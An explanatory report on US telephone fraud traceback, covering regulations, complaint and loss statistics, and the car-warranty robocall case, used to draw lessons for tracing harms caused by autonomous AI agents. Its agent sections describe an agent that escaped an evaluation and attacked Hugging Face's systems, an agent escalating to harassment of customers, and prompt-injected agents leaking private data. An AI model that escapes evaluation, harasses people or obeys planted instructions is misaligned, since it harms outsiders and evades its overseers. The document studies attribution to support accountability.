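# Lessons from telephone fraud traceback for attributing harms caused by autonomous AI agents

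## How phone calls and agents' actions pass through many companies

Telephone traceback is a way to find where an illegal phone call came from. A call usually passes through several phone companies, and each knows only its neighbours on the route, so an investigator starts at the receiving end and asks each company in turn who handed it the call. Since 2019 the United States has built regulations around this practice, largely to deal with scam calls from abroad. A similar problem now arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that work on a task by taking actions, such as sending messages, running code or buying things, with little step-by-step direction. An agent's action can also pass through several companies before it harms someone, and usually no single company has records of the whole route.

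Robocalls and spoofing can both be legal. A robocall is a call from an automatic dialling system that plays a prerecorded or artificial voice. Schools use robocalls to announce closures, as the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) notes, and clinics use them to remind patients of appointments. Spoofing means displaying a false caller name or number, which can be done for honest reasons, such as hiding the number of a domestic violence shelter. US law forbids spoofing with intent to defraud or cause harm, and it forbids most robocalls to mobile phones without the recipient's consent. Americans received about 4.2 billion robocalls, legal and illegal, in April 2026, or around 13 per person.

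### One scam call, hop by hop

On 1 May 2026 three employees of Blue-Grace Logistics got calls on their personal mobile phones from someone who claimed to work in the company's IT department. The caller wanted them to search for internal emails and forward them. Their phones showed Blue-Grace's toll-free number. TeleVoIPs, which provides service for that number, found that the calls had not come from its network. This confirmed that the number had been spoofed, but TeleVoIPs could not establish anything else.

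*Notification of Suspected Illegal Traffic* (2026), a letter from the US telephone regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), gives the calls' route as far back as anyone managed to follow it. A firm called GUGUcompany passed the calls to a Swiss provider, TheSwissXperts, which passed them to RGTN USA in New York. RGTN USA then carried them onto the US network. The Industry Traceback Group, the industry body that runs tracebacks, wrote to GUGUcompany and got no reply. Nobody outside GUGUcompany knows whether it served the caller directly or took the calls from yet another firm.

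The originating provider is the phone company whose customer places a call, and the terminating provider is the one whose customer receives it. Intermediate providers carry the call between them. An intermediate provider in the US that takes a call directly from a foreign company and passes it to another US provider is the gateway provider, which was RGTN's role here. Upstream means towards the caller, downstream means towards the person called, and each handover is a hop. A call can take many hops. *Scam Robocalls* (2022), by the National Consumer Law Center and Electronic Privacy Information Center, charts foreign traffic passing through four levels of US providers. A company's role can also change from one call to the next. Under the gateway rules that the FCC published in the Federal Register (2022), a company is a gateway provider only for the calls it takes from abroad, and if a call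 leaves the US and comes back, the company that readmits it becomes a gateway provider for that call.

The FCC based that definition on what a gateway provider can know. The provider may not know who placed a call or from where, but it knows which company handed the call over, as does every other carrier on the route. Frankel (2019), in *Written Testimony of David Frankel*, explained to a US Senate committee that phone companies have long kept a record of each call they handle, mainly for billing. (Frankel runs ZipDX, a small telecommunications firm, and has worked on robocalls since 2012.) With the number dialled and the time, a carrier in the middle of the route can find a call in its records and see which company sent it. The terminating provider also has the displayed number, which is no help if the number is false. Only the originating provider deals with the caller as a customer.

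### How false numbers and mass calling became easy

The old telephone network had few carriers, and they trusted one another to pass on correct numbers without any cryptographic check. *Secure Telephone Identity Problem Statement and Requirements* (Peterson, Schulzrinne and Tschofenig, 2014), written for the internet's technical standards body, explains that this worked because the carriers were easy to identify and the law could punish those that misbehaved.

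According to Frankel, phone companies' checks on callers' numbers first weakened before internet calling. Businesses with their own switchboards could tell the phone company which extension was placing a call, and the phone company checked that the number belonged to that business. In the 1990s, businesses began buying incoming and outgoing service from different companies. The outgoing carrier often didn't know which numbers its customer held, and carriers turned the check off instead of asking.

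Internet calling, or VoIP, then let almost anyone become a phone company. A VoIP provider can run on rented computers in any country, and it can be a customer in one deal and a carrier in the next. Peterson and colleagues distinguish two uses of false numbers. In impersonation, the caller uses a number the victim trusts, as happened at Blue-Grace. In anonymisation, the caller doesn't care whose number appears and may switch numbers constantly, so investigators can't group the calls by number and have to look up each one at every carrier.

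Falling prices mattered at least as much. Fifty years ago a long-distance call within the US cost 25 to 50 cents a minute, and carriers rounded up to the full minute, according to the FCC's *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025), a report to Congress. Wholesale rates to US mobile phones are now below one cent a minute from almost anywhere in the world. Providers also began billing in six-second steps, which lowers the bill for a caller whose targets mostly hang up at once.

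In a worked example from Frankel's testimony, a robocaller places 200,000 calls a day for about $400. One call in a thousand reaches someone who presses 1 to hear more, and a quarter of those 200 people pay $100 each. Over 20 working days, the scheme takes in $100,000 and spends $8,000 on calls and $20,000 on the staff who talk to victims. These are one executive's round numbers from 2019, but they show that calls are cheap enough for the scheme to profit even though only one call in 4,000 earns anything.

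In the same example, the originating provider clears about $4,000 a month from this one customer. The National Consumer Law Center (2022) estimates that each provider on the path earns a fraction of a cent per answered call. Frankel argued that complaints and countermeasures cost the big consumer carriers far more than that. So the small firms near the source have the most to gain from illegal calls, and one of them is the only company that has the caller as a customer.

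### One agent's action

Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, define AI agents as goal-directed software that plans, acts and corrects itself over many steps, using tools, with some autonomy. They use "agent" as a technical term, without implying that the software has a legal agent's authority to bind another person.

The following example slightly extends a case from *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026). An operator, the company that sets an agent running, tells its agent to reduce cancellations. Guilt-laden messages work, and the agent escalates until its messages to customers amount to harassment. The operator's agent software sends text to a model vendor, the company that runs the underlying AI model, and the model's reply determines the next step. In this example, that step is to hand the writing to a second agent, which a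 marketing firm runs and which sends its messages through an outside email service. The sequence from operator to agent to further agents and tools is called a delegation chain.

Chocron and colleagues set out what the operator, the vendor and the victim can each observe, and the same reasoning extends to the second agent and the email service:

| Party | Records it can hold | What it usually cannot see |
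|---|---|---|
| Operator | The goal, the instructions, the tools on offer and, if it keeps logs, each step its own agent took | What the second agent did with the task |
| Model vendor | The text of each request and reply, the time, the session and the account | What the agent then did in the outside world |
| Marketing firm running the second agent | The request it received and its own agent's use of tools | Who first set the task, unless the request included that |
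| Email service | The sending account, the message, the recipient and the time | Which agent or model wrote the message |
| Customer | The messages and the sender's address | The companies behind that address |

Logs often don't record the link between agents. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which one agent passes a task to another, which uses a third party's add-on to query an outside service and gets sensitive data back. The log shows the second agent's query but not that the first agent started the task, so an investigator may not know on whose behalf the query was made.

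Each carrier can find a call because the number dialled and the time of the call stay the same at every hop. An agent's task, however, changes form as it moves. For example, an instruction becomes a prompt, then a request to another agent, then an email. A task can also split across several agents and many sessions. Carriers logged calls because they billed for them, but Nian and colleagues find that handovers between agents are often missing from existing records or only weakly represented in them.

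A phone carrier's record of a call contains little more than the phone numbers, the time, and the carriers directly before and after it, while a model vendor can keep the full text of the model's inputs and outputs, linked to an account. In that respect, agents' actions seem easier to trace, but the right session can be hard to find among the vendor's many others. If the operator runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines, no vendor has a record.

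The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, shows this split in practice. Hugging Face detected and contained an autonomous attack on its systems, then began to reconstruct what the agent had done. OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its evaluations, from which an agent had escaped. According to Chocron and colleagues, the attack was traced to OpenAI only when the two investigations connected, because the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify the vendor. Both companies were investigating in earnest. Attribution would have been much harder if the vendor had had no internal alarm or the operator had had reason to hide.

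### What "who did it?" can mean

The question runs together at least four others:

1. Through which companies did the call or task pass?
2. Which account started it?
3. Which person or organisation stands behind the account?
4. Who must answer for the harm?

Attribution means linking a harmful event to an account (the second question) and then linking that account to whoever is behind it (the third). Answering the first question often leads to those answers. The Blue-Grace trace provided only part of the answer to the first question and did not reach the other two.

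A more successful investigation shows why the fourth question is separate. Two days before New Hampshire's 2024 Democratic presidential primary, voters received robocalls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice encouraged them not to vote. The FCC identified Lingo Telecom as the apparent originating provider and Steve Kramer as the man behind the calls. It fined Kramer $6 million for the deceptive caller ID. It also proposed a $2 million penalty against Lingo over how it had vouched for the number, and later settled with the company. Because the two were pursued for different failings, identifying Kramer did not by itself determine Lingo's liability.

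Linking an account to a person may be as uncertain for agents as it is for phone calls. The method Chocron and colleagues propose ends at an account with a model vendor. An outside authority would need legal process to learn more, and what it learned would depend on what the vendor had checked. Frankel complained of overseas callers whom US providers knew only by a Gmail address, and a vendor's account details may be no better.

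The fourth question is harder still, because even a perfect trace may lead to an operator who did not intend the harm. For example, an agent may read a web page on which an attacker has planted instructions, and start copying out private data. Tang and Saadé say responsibility could lie with the developer, the platform that hosted the agent, the organisation that deployed it, the person or organisation it acted for, or whoever manipulated it. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for building rules into the design of agent systems, calls for records of who requested an action, which agent planned it, which agent carried it out, with what tool and under whose authority. If a log records only "the agent decided", nobody can later tell a delegated decision from one the software reached on its own.

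### The US measures and the argument behind them

The TRACED Act, which became law on 30 December 2019, is the basis for many of the tools the FCC now uses against illegal calls. The main ones are:

- **Traceback.** Providers have had to answer traceback requests promptly since May 2021, and within 24 hours since January 2024.
- **Call signing.** Originating and terminating providers had until 30 June 2021 to adopt STIR/SHAKEN, the standards for digitally signing a caller's number, on the internet-based parts of their networks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Imposes Robocall Obligations on Gateway Providers* (2022).
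- **A provider register.** Under rules that date from 2020, providers must file in the Robocall Mitigation Database, and other providers may not take calls directly from a company that is missing from it.
- **Duties on gateways.** In May 2022 the FCC adopted rules that make gateway providers sign unsigned calls from abroad, check the companies that send them traffic and take reasonable steps against illegal calls.

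The FCC's May 2026 proposals, *Call Authentication Trust Anchor*, would tighten several of these rules because the FCC thinks some providers still aren't doing enough.

The case for tracing harmful traffic to its source is that someone can then act against the source, which reduces harm. Frankel argued that illegal calls are most concentrated where they enter the network, so a few traced examples can expose a provider that carries millions. He estimated that thirty providers, each with 100 million robocalls a month, would have accounted for all the illegal robocalls of the time. The provider can drop the customer, and if it won't, the next company downstream can refuse the provider's calls. Similarly, Chocron and colleagues argue that a vendor that knows which account is responsible for an agent can warn the operator, slow the agent down or shut it off. Tang and Saadé are more doubtful. They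 point out that traditional approaches assume that finding the culprit makes consequences possible, which is far from clear when an agent acted within the authority its operator gave it.

The argument can also fail for practical reasons. A trace may stop at a company that doesn't answer inquiries. The firm best placed to cut off a caller may be earning money from that caller. The National Consumer Law Center found that small VoIP providers that get caught can change their names and keep operating. According to the Congressional Research Service, robocall totals often drop after a crackdown, then rise again as callers find ways around it.

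## Whether illegal calls fell

Several large robocall campaigns have collapsed since 2021, and Americans now complain about robocalls roughly half as often, but reported losses to phone fraud have grown. Nobody can count illegal calls directly, because a call's legality depends on what the recipient agreed to and what the caller intended, and carriers' call records contain neither. Regulators and companies rely on indirect measures, which often give conflicting results.

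### Volume, complaints and losses

The most quoted figure comes from YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app and estimates how many robocalls Americans receive. The annual total has stayed between about 50 and 55 billion for five years, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*, with 52.8 billion in 2024 and 52.5 billion in 2025. It then fell slightly, to 48.7 billion in the 12 months to June 2026, the lowest 12-month total since November 2022, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026). But monthly volume has been climbing from a low in October 2025, and ConsumerAffairs (2026) put July's figure at 4.35 billion, the highest in a year.

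The US effort achieved almost nothing if judged by that total, but the total includes lawful robocalls, which no regulator wants to stop. YouMail, which also sorts calls by type, counted more than 2.3 billion telemarketing and scam calls in December 2025 (56% of the total) and 2.13 billion in July 2026 (49%), so all of the growth between those two months was in other kinds of call.

Even the telemarketing and scam category mixes fraud with sales calls, some of them legal. YouMail's chief executive estimates that the category totals nearly 30 billion calls a year. The National Consumer Law Center estimated in 2022 that Americans got more than 33 million scam robocalls a day, or about 12 billion a year. State attorneys general who want stronger FCC rules cite 29.6 billion scam calls and texts in 2025 (Megaw, 2026, *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls*).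 Estimates of "scam calls" can thus differ by more than a factor of two, probably in large part because people define them differently.

Complaint counts partly avoid this problem, since few people complain about a reminder from their clinic. The FCC's count of illegal spoofing complaints fell 46%, from 53,763 in 2020 to 29,180 in 2024. The FCC also counts complaints about sales calls to numbers on the Do Not Call Registry, the national list of people who have opted out of telemarketing. Those fell until 2023 and then rose by a quarter in 2024. The FCC can count one complaint under up to three categories, so the category totals can't be added together.

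The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, receives far more complaints than the FCC and separates those about robocalls from those about live callers. The table below lists the FCC's figures alongside those in the FTC's *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025) and the fraud losses in its statement to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026).

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
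|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing complaints to the FCC | 57,075 | 39,744 | 31,594 | 29,180 | n/a |
| Do Not Call complaints to the FCC | 97,677 | 70,753 | 57,917 | 73,028 | n/a |
| Robocall complaints to the FTC (years to September) | 3.43m | 1.84m | 1.16m | 1.10m | 1.60m |
| Live-call complaints to the FTC (years to September) | 1.10m | 0.89m | 0.73m | 0.76m | 0.80m |
| Reported losses to all fraud | over $6bn | nearly $9bn | over $10bn | over $12bn | $15.9bn |

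Robocall complaints to the FTC fell by two thirds in three years and then rose by 46% in one. The FTC stresses that total complaints are still about 48% below their 2021 level, but starting from 2021 makes the decline look larger because an enormous campaign about car warranties was at its height that year. Robocall complaints had already peaked in fiscal 2017, as the law firm Orrick notes in *FTC reports to Congress on National Do Not Call Registry* (2026). The TRACED Act came two years after that peak, so it can't have caused the whole decline.

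The FTC does not verify complaints, and their number depends on people's willingness to file them. People don't report calls that their phones silently block, and they may stop reporting the calls they do receive if earlier complaints brought no result.

Losses are a poor measure of calls, though they are closest to what people care about. The $15.9 billion for 2025 covers fraud by every contact method, and about half of it went to investment scams. Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026) puts losses from scams that began with a phone call at $1.1 billion, but doesn't separate robocalls from live calls. The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) found that phone calls featured in 11% of the reports that named both a loss and a method of contact, and that they were still the costliest method among people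 aged 80 and over.

The totals are also sensitive to a few very large losses. The FTC attributes much of the growth since 2020 to more people reporting losses of $100,000 or more, which could happen without any increase in calls. Most victims also never report the fraud. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8% of them complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, and its highest estimate of the true cost of fraud in 2024 is $195.9 billion. The estimate from a Gallup survey was about $68 billion for 2025. Because these estimates differ so widely, a change of a few billion dollars in reported losses is weak evidence of whether phone measures are working.

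### The car-warranty calls

The best evidence that enforcement can work comes from the car warranty robocalls, which most Americans with a phone probably remember. A recorded voice warned that the recipient's car warranty was about to lapse. People who pressed 1 reached an operator, who asked about the car and passed them to a salesperson. The callers, who could not extend anyone's warranty, were finding customers for companies that sold vehicle service contracts and paid a commission for each lead.

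The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2023) traces the calls to ten linked companies in the US, Panama and Hungary, including Sumco Panama. From January to March 2021 the group placed about 5.19 billion calls to 550 million phone numbers, or roughly nine per number, using seven nearly identical recordings. Courts had already banned two of its organisers from telemarketing, Roy Cox in 2013 and Aaron Jones in 2017, but they kept telemarketing through an international network of companies.

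On 7 July 2022 the FCC permitted US phone companies to stop carrying the group's traffic, and it later ordered them to block the calls (FCC, 2022). The FCC's chair said in a statement that this was the first time the agency had ordered every phone company to block a caller.

The calls then fell by 80% within 24 hours, according to *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy* (Rupy, 2026), given to a US House subcommittee. Rupy cites the FCC's own order, so the figure comes from the agency whose action it supports. Robokiller, a call-blocking company, separately counted just under a billion car-warranty calls in June 2022 and fewer than 7 million in September. The FCC chair's claim of a 99% reduction also relies on Robokiller's data, so it isn't further confirmation. But Robokiller sells protection from robocalls, so it has little reason to exaggerate the fall, which would still be large even if its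 counts were quite inaccurate.

The calls ended when carriers stopped delivering them in July 2022. The FCC proposed a fine that December and imposed it in August 2023, at $299,997,000, or $9,000 for each of 33,333 sampled calls. The companies never replied. The calls had been gone for about a year by then, so the fine can't have stopped them, and the earlier telemarketing bans hadn't either.

No other scam seems to have replaced the warranty calls at anything like the same scale. Clark.com's *New Report* relays a later Robokiller report, which found that the warranty calls had "virtually vanished" and that telemarketers now made most unwanted calls. Health insurance was first on its list of scam topics for 2023, with about 103 million calls. The warranty campaign had made nearly ten times that many in one month.

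Total call volume is harder to reconcile with a real reduction. Robokiller counted almost 13 billion car-warranty calls in 2021, according to CBS News' *Americans received almost 13 billion robocalls offering car warranties in 2021* (2022). That would be about a quarter of YouMail's total for all robocalls, yet after the warranty calls vanished, YouMail's total stayed above 50 billion a year. The two companies count differently, so subtracting one figure from the other would be a mistake, but other calls must have replaced most of the warranty calls. By late 2025 the most prominent were offers of pre-approved loans and debt relief. Telecompetitor describes hundreds of millions of these a month, spread across thousands of numbers that are each used for only a few calls.

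Some of the same people may be behind the newer calls, since Cox and Jones had kept operating after being banned. But the counts classify calls by what the recording says, so they can't show whether a caller has switched scripts.

Calls from other campaigns have fallen sharply after enforcement. Robokiller recorded an 88% fall in student-loan scam calls in December 2022, after an FCC notice about the network behind them. Rupy cites a 50% fall in timeshare and vacation calls in 2017 and a 60% fall in unlawful health insurance calls in 2019. The health insurance figure is less encouraging than it sounds, because Robokiller listed health insurance first among call topics in 2023.

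The warranty operation was easier to block because it was centralised, as Robokiller (2022) pointed out. Carriers had one group to block, and investigators could recognise its calls by their nearly identical recordings. Someone using AI agents for fraud could have them write a different message to each victim, which would make the messages much harder to link. The warranty case is therefore probably close to the best result that carrier-level blocking can achieve, and a poor guide to how well it would work against agents.

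### How callers adapted

In *Illegal Robocalls and Call-Based Fraud*, USTelecom, the trade association that leads the Industry Traceback Group, describes criminals moving from indiscriminate robocalls to chosen victims, sometimes knowing which bank the victim uses. Scammers who talk to people live make far fewer calls, so systems that look for high volume are less likely to flag them.

The complaint figures only partly support this account. The share of FTC complaints that were about live calls rose from 22% in 2021 to 31% in 2025, but mostly because complaints about robocalls fell faster. Complaints about live calls fell by 27% over the same period, although they have risen slightly since 2023. If robocallers had switched to live calls in large numbers, we would expect more complaints about them. However, victims of a skilled live caller may not realise for some time that they have anything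 to complain about.

Other callers have changed how they get onto the network. Some hack a business's private branch exchange, its internal phone system, and place calls through it, so the business's carrier sees traffic from an established customer. A trace can succeed at every hop and still end at a victim of the fraudster. The Industry Traceback Group found about 45 cases in 2025 in which spoofed calls came from a compromised calling platform and carried the highest grade of attestation. That number is small, but it covers only the calls the group traced.

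SIM boxes are a bigger concern. A SIM box holds many mobile SIM cards. It receives calls over the internet, possibly from abroad, and sends each one out through a SIM card so that it looks like a local call from an ordinary mobile. The calls start inside a major carrier's network, so they bypass the STIR/SHAKEN checks. Spreading them over many SIM cards also makes one operation look like many unrelated customers. Commsrisk's *Top US Expert Slams FCC for ‘Intentionally’ Hiding Robocall Crime Statistics* points to a long rise in illegal calls traced to the big US mobile networks, which would fit with growing use of SIM boxes.

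Rupy reads this as a sign of success. SIM boxes cost more than internet calling, so callers may be using them because cheaper routes are closing. The equipment must also be in the US, which gives police a place to search and someone to arrest, even if the people who profit are overseas. The industry set up a task force with the wireless carriers, and Rupy cites USTelecom's report that illegal calls from SIM boxes have since declined, but gives no figure.

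Fraud has also grown outside phone calls. Reported losses to scams on social media rose from $261 million in 2020 to $2.1 billion in 2025, according to the FTC. Internet platforms were the first point of contact in about 48% of the complaints in the National Consumers League's *Top Scams of 2025* (2026), but those 1,376 self-reported complaints are weak evidence about the country as a whole. Some of these scammers may have given up on phone calls, but many would surely have gone to social media anyway, because buying an ad there lets them choose victims by age and interests.

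### Why fewer traces end abroad

About half of the traces in 2020 ended at a foreign origin. In 2025 fewer than 10% did, according to TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*. TransNexus, a call-authentication software firm, was summarizing what the Industry Traceback Group told the FCC.

The scammers have not necessarily moved to the United States. The group relies on providers to report their own locations, including in the Robocall Mitigation Database. In 2025, an average of 30 or more new providers appeared in traces each month. Most had filed as US companies, and some filings used stolen identities. If a foreign operation registers a US company and sends its calls through it, the trace ends in the US. A SIM box has the same effect, because the first phone company to receive the call is American.

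The sample is also selective. The group traces suspected illegal calls that outside sources report to it, and it can't follow up on all of them. If those sources start reporting more calls impersonating banks and fewer bulk sales calls, the foreign share can change even if no caller has moved. TransNexus notes that the traces may not reflect illegal calls overall.

Rupy's testimony shows that the figure is a poor guide to who is behind the calls. It repeats the share of under 10% but also cites an estimate that Americans lost $10 billion in 2024 to scams based in Southeast Asia. That estimate includes text and online fraud, so the two numbers don't strictly conflict, but the people organising the fraud can clearly be far from where a trace ends.

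The shift has some practical value. The FTC explains that gathering evidence abroad is slow and expensive, that many countries won't enforce civil penalties, and that the threat of a civil case may not deter people already willing to commit crimes. It therefore prioritizes cases against US companies that help foreign scammers. A trace that ends at a US company gives the FTC someone to sue, provided the company doesn't exist only on paper.

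### Countries that chose differently

The UK decided not to adopt call signing. It has turned instead to the simpler measure of blocking calls from abroad that show a domestic number, which Finland, Singapore and Australia also use. The carrier at the border compares the number with the route the call took, so it doesn't need to know who is calling or trust anyone's signature. A domestic number on a foreign route usually means something is wrong. The main exception is a customer travelling with a mobile phone, so for mobile numbers the carrier has to check whether the phone is abroad.

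A rule like this could have stopped the calls to Blue-Grace's employees, which reached New York from a Swiss provider while showing a US toll-free number. It would be more disruptive in the US than in a small country, because many American businesses have call centres overseas that lawfully display US numbers. It would not stop calls made through SIM boxes or by callers who rent a real domestic number from a domestic provider.

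It is hard to say whether these countries have done better. Commsrisk's publisher, Eric Priezkalns, insists that US regulators have protected consumers far worse than their counterparts elsewhere, but the only foreign data he offers are complaints in the UK. Since June 2021 people there have complained more about live calls than automated ones, the reverse of the US pattern. Complaints about live calls haven't fallen much in the UK either. This comparison is between two countries' complaint systems, and doesn't show what changed after carriers began blocking calls at the border. It is weak support for the British approach, and if anything it suggests that neither country has found a good answer to live scam calls.

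### The dispute over the US approach

Rupy argues that enforcement works, and that Congress should strengthen it while letting carriers choose their own methods. Rupy says that a fixed checklist would soon be out of date because fraudsters switch tactics quickly, and that new telemarketing rules would mostly burden businesses that already obey the law. USTelecom likewise wants more prosecutions and "targeted regulation", and opposes making carriers spend money on call authentication for older networks. It says, without giving a source, that scam robocalls are down more than 80% from their peak.

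Neither Rupy nor USTelecom is neutral. Rupy testified in a personal capacity, but helped create the Industry Traceback Group and now works at a law firm for clients who want to stop robocalls and the impersonation of their brands. USTelecom's members are phone companies, which would bear much of the cost of stricter rules.

The critics' case comes largely from Tom Walker, who led fraud investigations for AT&T and T-Mobile US for 20 years, and from Priezkalns, who wrote on Commsrisk about Walker's submission to the FCC. They argue that the US has been reducing unwanted calls when it should be reducing fraud. Walker calculates that unwanted calls fell by 62% between July 2021 and December 2023, and that reported losses to fraud that began by phone rose by 91% between December 2023 and September 2025.

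That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the second period starts where the first one ends. Commsrisk itself reports that complaints about robocalls doubled between December 2024 and September 2025, so robocalls seem to have been rising for much of the time that losses were. The figures show that the improvement up to 2023 didn't last, but not that losses rise while calls fall.

Walker's argument about spoofing is stronger. The US has put great effort into verifying callers' numbers, which helps only if the numbers are false. Walker examined 1.77 million complaints made to the FTC between October 2024 and July 2025. Of the numbers in those complaints, 74% belonged to 23 providers, which hold about 19% of the assigned number ranges and mainly sell internet phone numbers to users and resellers. If callers were mostly making numbers up, the numbers should be spread across phone companies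 roughly in proportion to how many each holds. The concentration suggests that many callers rent the numbers they display.

The inference isn't conclusive, because spoofers don't have to choose numbers at random and might favour the ranges these providers hold. But it would explain why spoofing complaints to the FCC kept falling in 2024 while Do Not Call complaints rose. It also fits the loan campaigns, which used thousands of numbers and made few calls from each. A caller who rents a number is entitled to display it, and call signing would confirm that.

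The critics have interests of their own. Walker, an investigator, wants the government to spend more on investigators. Priezkalns, who writes with open contempt for the FCC, planned to raise money from readers for a fraud dashboard that competes with official accounts of the problem. None of this affects Walker's count of complaints, which anyone can repeat using the FTC's published data.

I think cutting off an identified caller works, as the industry says, but critics are right that it hasn't reduced phone fraud overall. Fraud might have become much worse without these measures, given how cheap calling has become, and in that case a flat total would be an achievement. We can't test this because there is no version of the US without the measures to compare with.

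Walker and Priezkalns disagree about what to do next. Walker considers traceback the most effective tool the US has, and says illegal calls persist because the FCC acts on only a tiny share of completed traces. Priezkalns finds it odd to call a tool effective when so little results from using it, and would fund investigators before any more technology.

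## How telephone traceback works and where it stops

Traceback starts with a single call that someone has already reported. The Industry Traceback Group only asks the companies that carried the call about that one call. It doesn't record calls or monitor networks.

### From a suspicious call to a result

The Industry Traceback Group's *Policies and Procedures* (2022) lets four kinds of outside party propose a call for tracing: phone companies on the group's steering committee, analytics firms that score calls for signs of fraud, enforcement agencies, and organisations that scammers impersonate or target. The group may charge these organisations a fee, and it can also start traces itself. Individuals aren't on the list, but calls they receive can still reach the group. YouMail's customers can flag a robocaller's voicemail, and YouMail passes the recording and call details to the group, according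 to the FCC's *Report to Congress* (2025). Other calls reach the group through honeypots, which are phone numbers that belong to no customer and exist to catch unwanted calls.

Staff then screen the request. The source must be credible and verifiable, staff must judge the traffic to be fraudulent, abusive or unlawful, and the trace must be worth the group's limited resources. The group can afford to be choosy because one call often represents a campaign of hundreds of thousands or millions with nearly identical messages. If the request passes, the trace runs as follows:

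1. Staff enter the calling number, the number called, the date and time, and a description into a secure online portal.
2. The portal notifies the terminating provider, which finds the call in its records and enters the name of the company that handed it over.
3. The portal sends the same query to that company. If the company is new to the portal, its downstream neighbour has to supply contact details.
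4. The queries continue until the originating provider identifies its customer or the trace reaches a dead end. If a company doesn't answer promptly, the portal closes the trace automatically.

The portal gives each company a label. "U.S. Origin" and "International Origin" are for originating providers. "U.S. Point of Entry" corresponds to the FCC's gateway provider, and "Foreign Point of Departure" is for the foreign company just upstream of it. The other two labels, "No Response" and "Not Found", mark failures. "Not Found" means the company can't find the call in its records.

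Every provider on the route has 24 hours to answer a traceback request. The FCC previously held only gateway providers to that deadline and told the rest to respond "fully and in a timely manner". Some companies opposed the change, but the FCC noted that none had argued that other providers were less able than gateways to comply. Each provider gets its own 24 hours, so a trace through five companies could take five days without anyone breaking the rule. The group's director, Joshua Bercu, told a US House subcommittee that work that once took months now takes hours or days (*Prepared Testimony of Joshua M. Bercu*, 2025).

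The group can't disconnect anyone, but it may refer the case to an enforcement agency. The originating provider decides whether to warn or drop its customer. The group usually tells the other carriers on the route only where the trace ended.

A trace can be useful even if nobody identifies the caller. Bercu describes an anonymous threat to a rural high school in West Virginia. The state police didn't know which phone company to contact, but within hours the group had found the originating provider and the calling number. The police learned that the call wasn't local, which helped them clear the school and reunite students with their families.

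### What replaced the subpoenas

In the early days of traceback, a US agency had to subpoena every company on a call's route, according to the FCC. It had to send the subpoenas one at a time, because each company's answer identified the next company to subpoena. The Industry Traceback Group's *U.S.–ASEAN Regional Traceback Workshop* (2026), a web page for governments in Southeast Asia, quotes the FCC on an investigation that would have needed at least four subpoenas and two to three months. With traceback, it took less than 24 hours. The FCC probably picked a flattering case, but traceback removes a legal step at each hop, so it should save a lot of time on any long route.

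Agencies still use subpoenas, but they can now send one to the Industry Traceback Group and get back the whole known route of a call. The group received 330 subpoenas and similar demands in 2024, up from 198 in 2023 (Industry Traceback Group, 2025).

Carriers need legal permission to answer these queries because section 222 of the Communications Act restricts what they may disclose about customers and their calls. The group relies on an exception, section 222(d)(2), which lets a carrier share records to protect its own rights or property, or to protect users and other carriers from fraudulent, abusive or unlawful use of the service. The screening criteria exist partly to satisfy this exception. The group's procedures require a good-faith belief that the traffic is illegal or abusive, or the customer's approval, before anyone asks a carrier for records.

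The exception permits a carrier to answer, and the FCC's 24-hour rule requires it to. The group's official status comes from the TRACED Act, which directed the FCC to register a single consortium for tracebacks, as the FCC's *Enforcement Bureau Requests Information on the Status of Private-Led Traceback Efforts* (2026) explains. The FCC chose the group in July 2020 and has kept it in the role since. No other organisation applied in 2024.

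Customers' identities get more protection than the names of carriers. Rupy notes that agencies can see trace results in the portal. Except in emergencies, however, the group's procedures require legal process before it gives law enforcement specific customer or call records. Under the group's proposal for Southeast Asia, the only information carriers would share across borders is the call's route. Police would obtain the customer's identity in the customer's own country, under that country's law.

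The group wants stronger legal protection. Bercu asked Congress to shield it from nuisance lawsuits and to create a safe harbour for carriers that share data to prevent fraud, because privacy rules can discourage this sharing. Rupy supports the Foreign Robocall Elimination Act, a bill that would give immunity for receiving, sharing and publishing traceback information.

### What the RGTN traces settled

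The three calls to Blue-Grace's employees came within 42 minutes of one another. Ten minutes after the last one, the company emailed TeleVoIPs, which replied about an hour later. Blue-Grace complained to the FCC on 4 May 2026. The FCC had the group trace the calls and received the results on 4 June in response to a subpoena.

All three traces stopped at the same company. The table sets out what the investigation established, and how.

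| Question | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Did the calls come from Blue-Grace's own phone service? | No | TeleVoIPs checked its system |
| Which company brought them into the US? | RGTN USA | Traceback |
| Which company handed them to RGTN? | TheSwissXperts | Traceback |
| Which company handed them to TheSwissXperts? | GUGUcompany | Traceback |
| Was the caller GUGUcompany's own customer? | Unknown | GUGUcompany didn't reply |
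| Which account placed the calls, and who was behind it? | Unknown | No provider identified a customer |
| Were the calls illegal? | Apparently | The false number and the caller's story |

The FCC could answer the last question without knowing who had called, because the calls themselves were plainly deceptive. That was enough for it to find an apparent violation of the law against fraudulent spoofing.

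The same route appeared in other traces. Between January and May 2026, RGTN took calls from TheSwissXperts that displayed the numbers of a Texas police department and a US customs office in Virginia. It also carried robocalls impersonating Coinbase, Amazon and Walmart. Some of these robocalls reached honeypots run by Verizon and Frankel's firm, ZipDX. The honeypot numbers didn't belong to ordinary customers, so nobody could have consented to the calls. In April, a hoax emergency call on the same route led to the evacuation of about 500 conference attendees from a museum in New Jersey.

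The shared route is evidence about the companies that carried these calls. The FCC doesn't claim that one person made them all, and unrelated criminals may have used the same cheap supplier. Although none of the callers had been identified, the route gave the FCC grounds to act against RGTN, which could lose the ability to pass calls to other US carriers.

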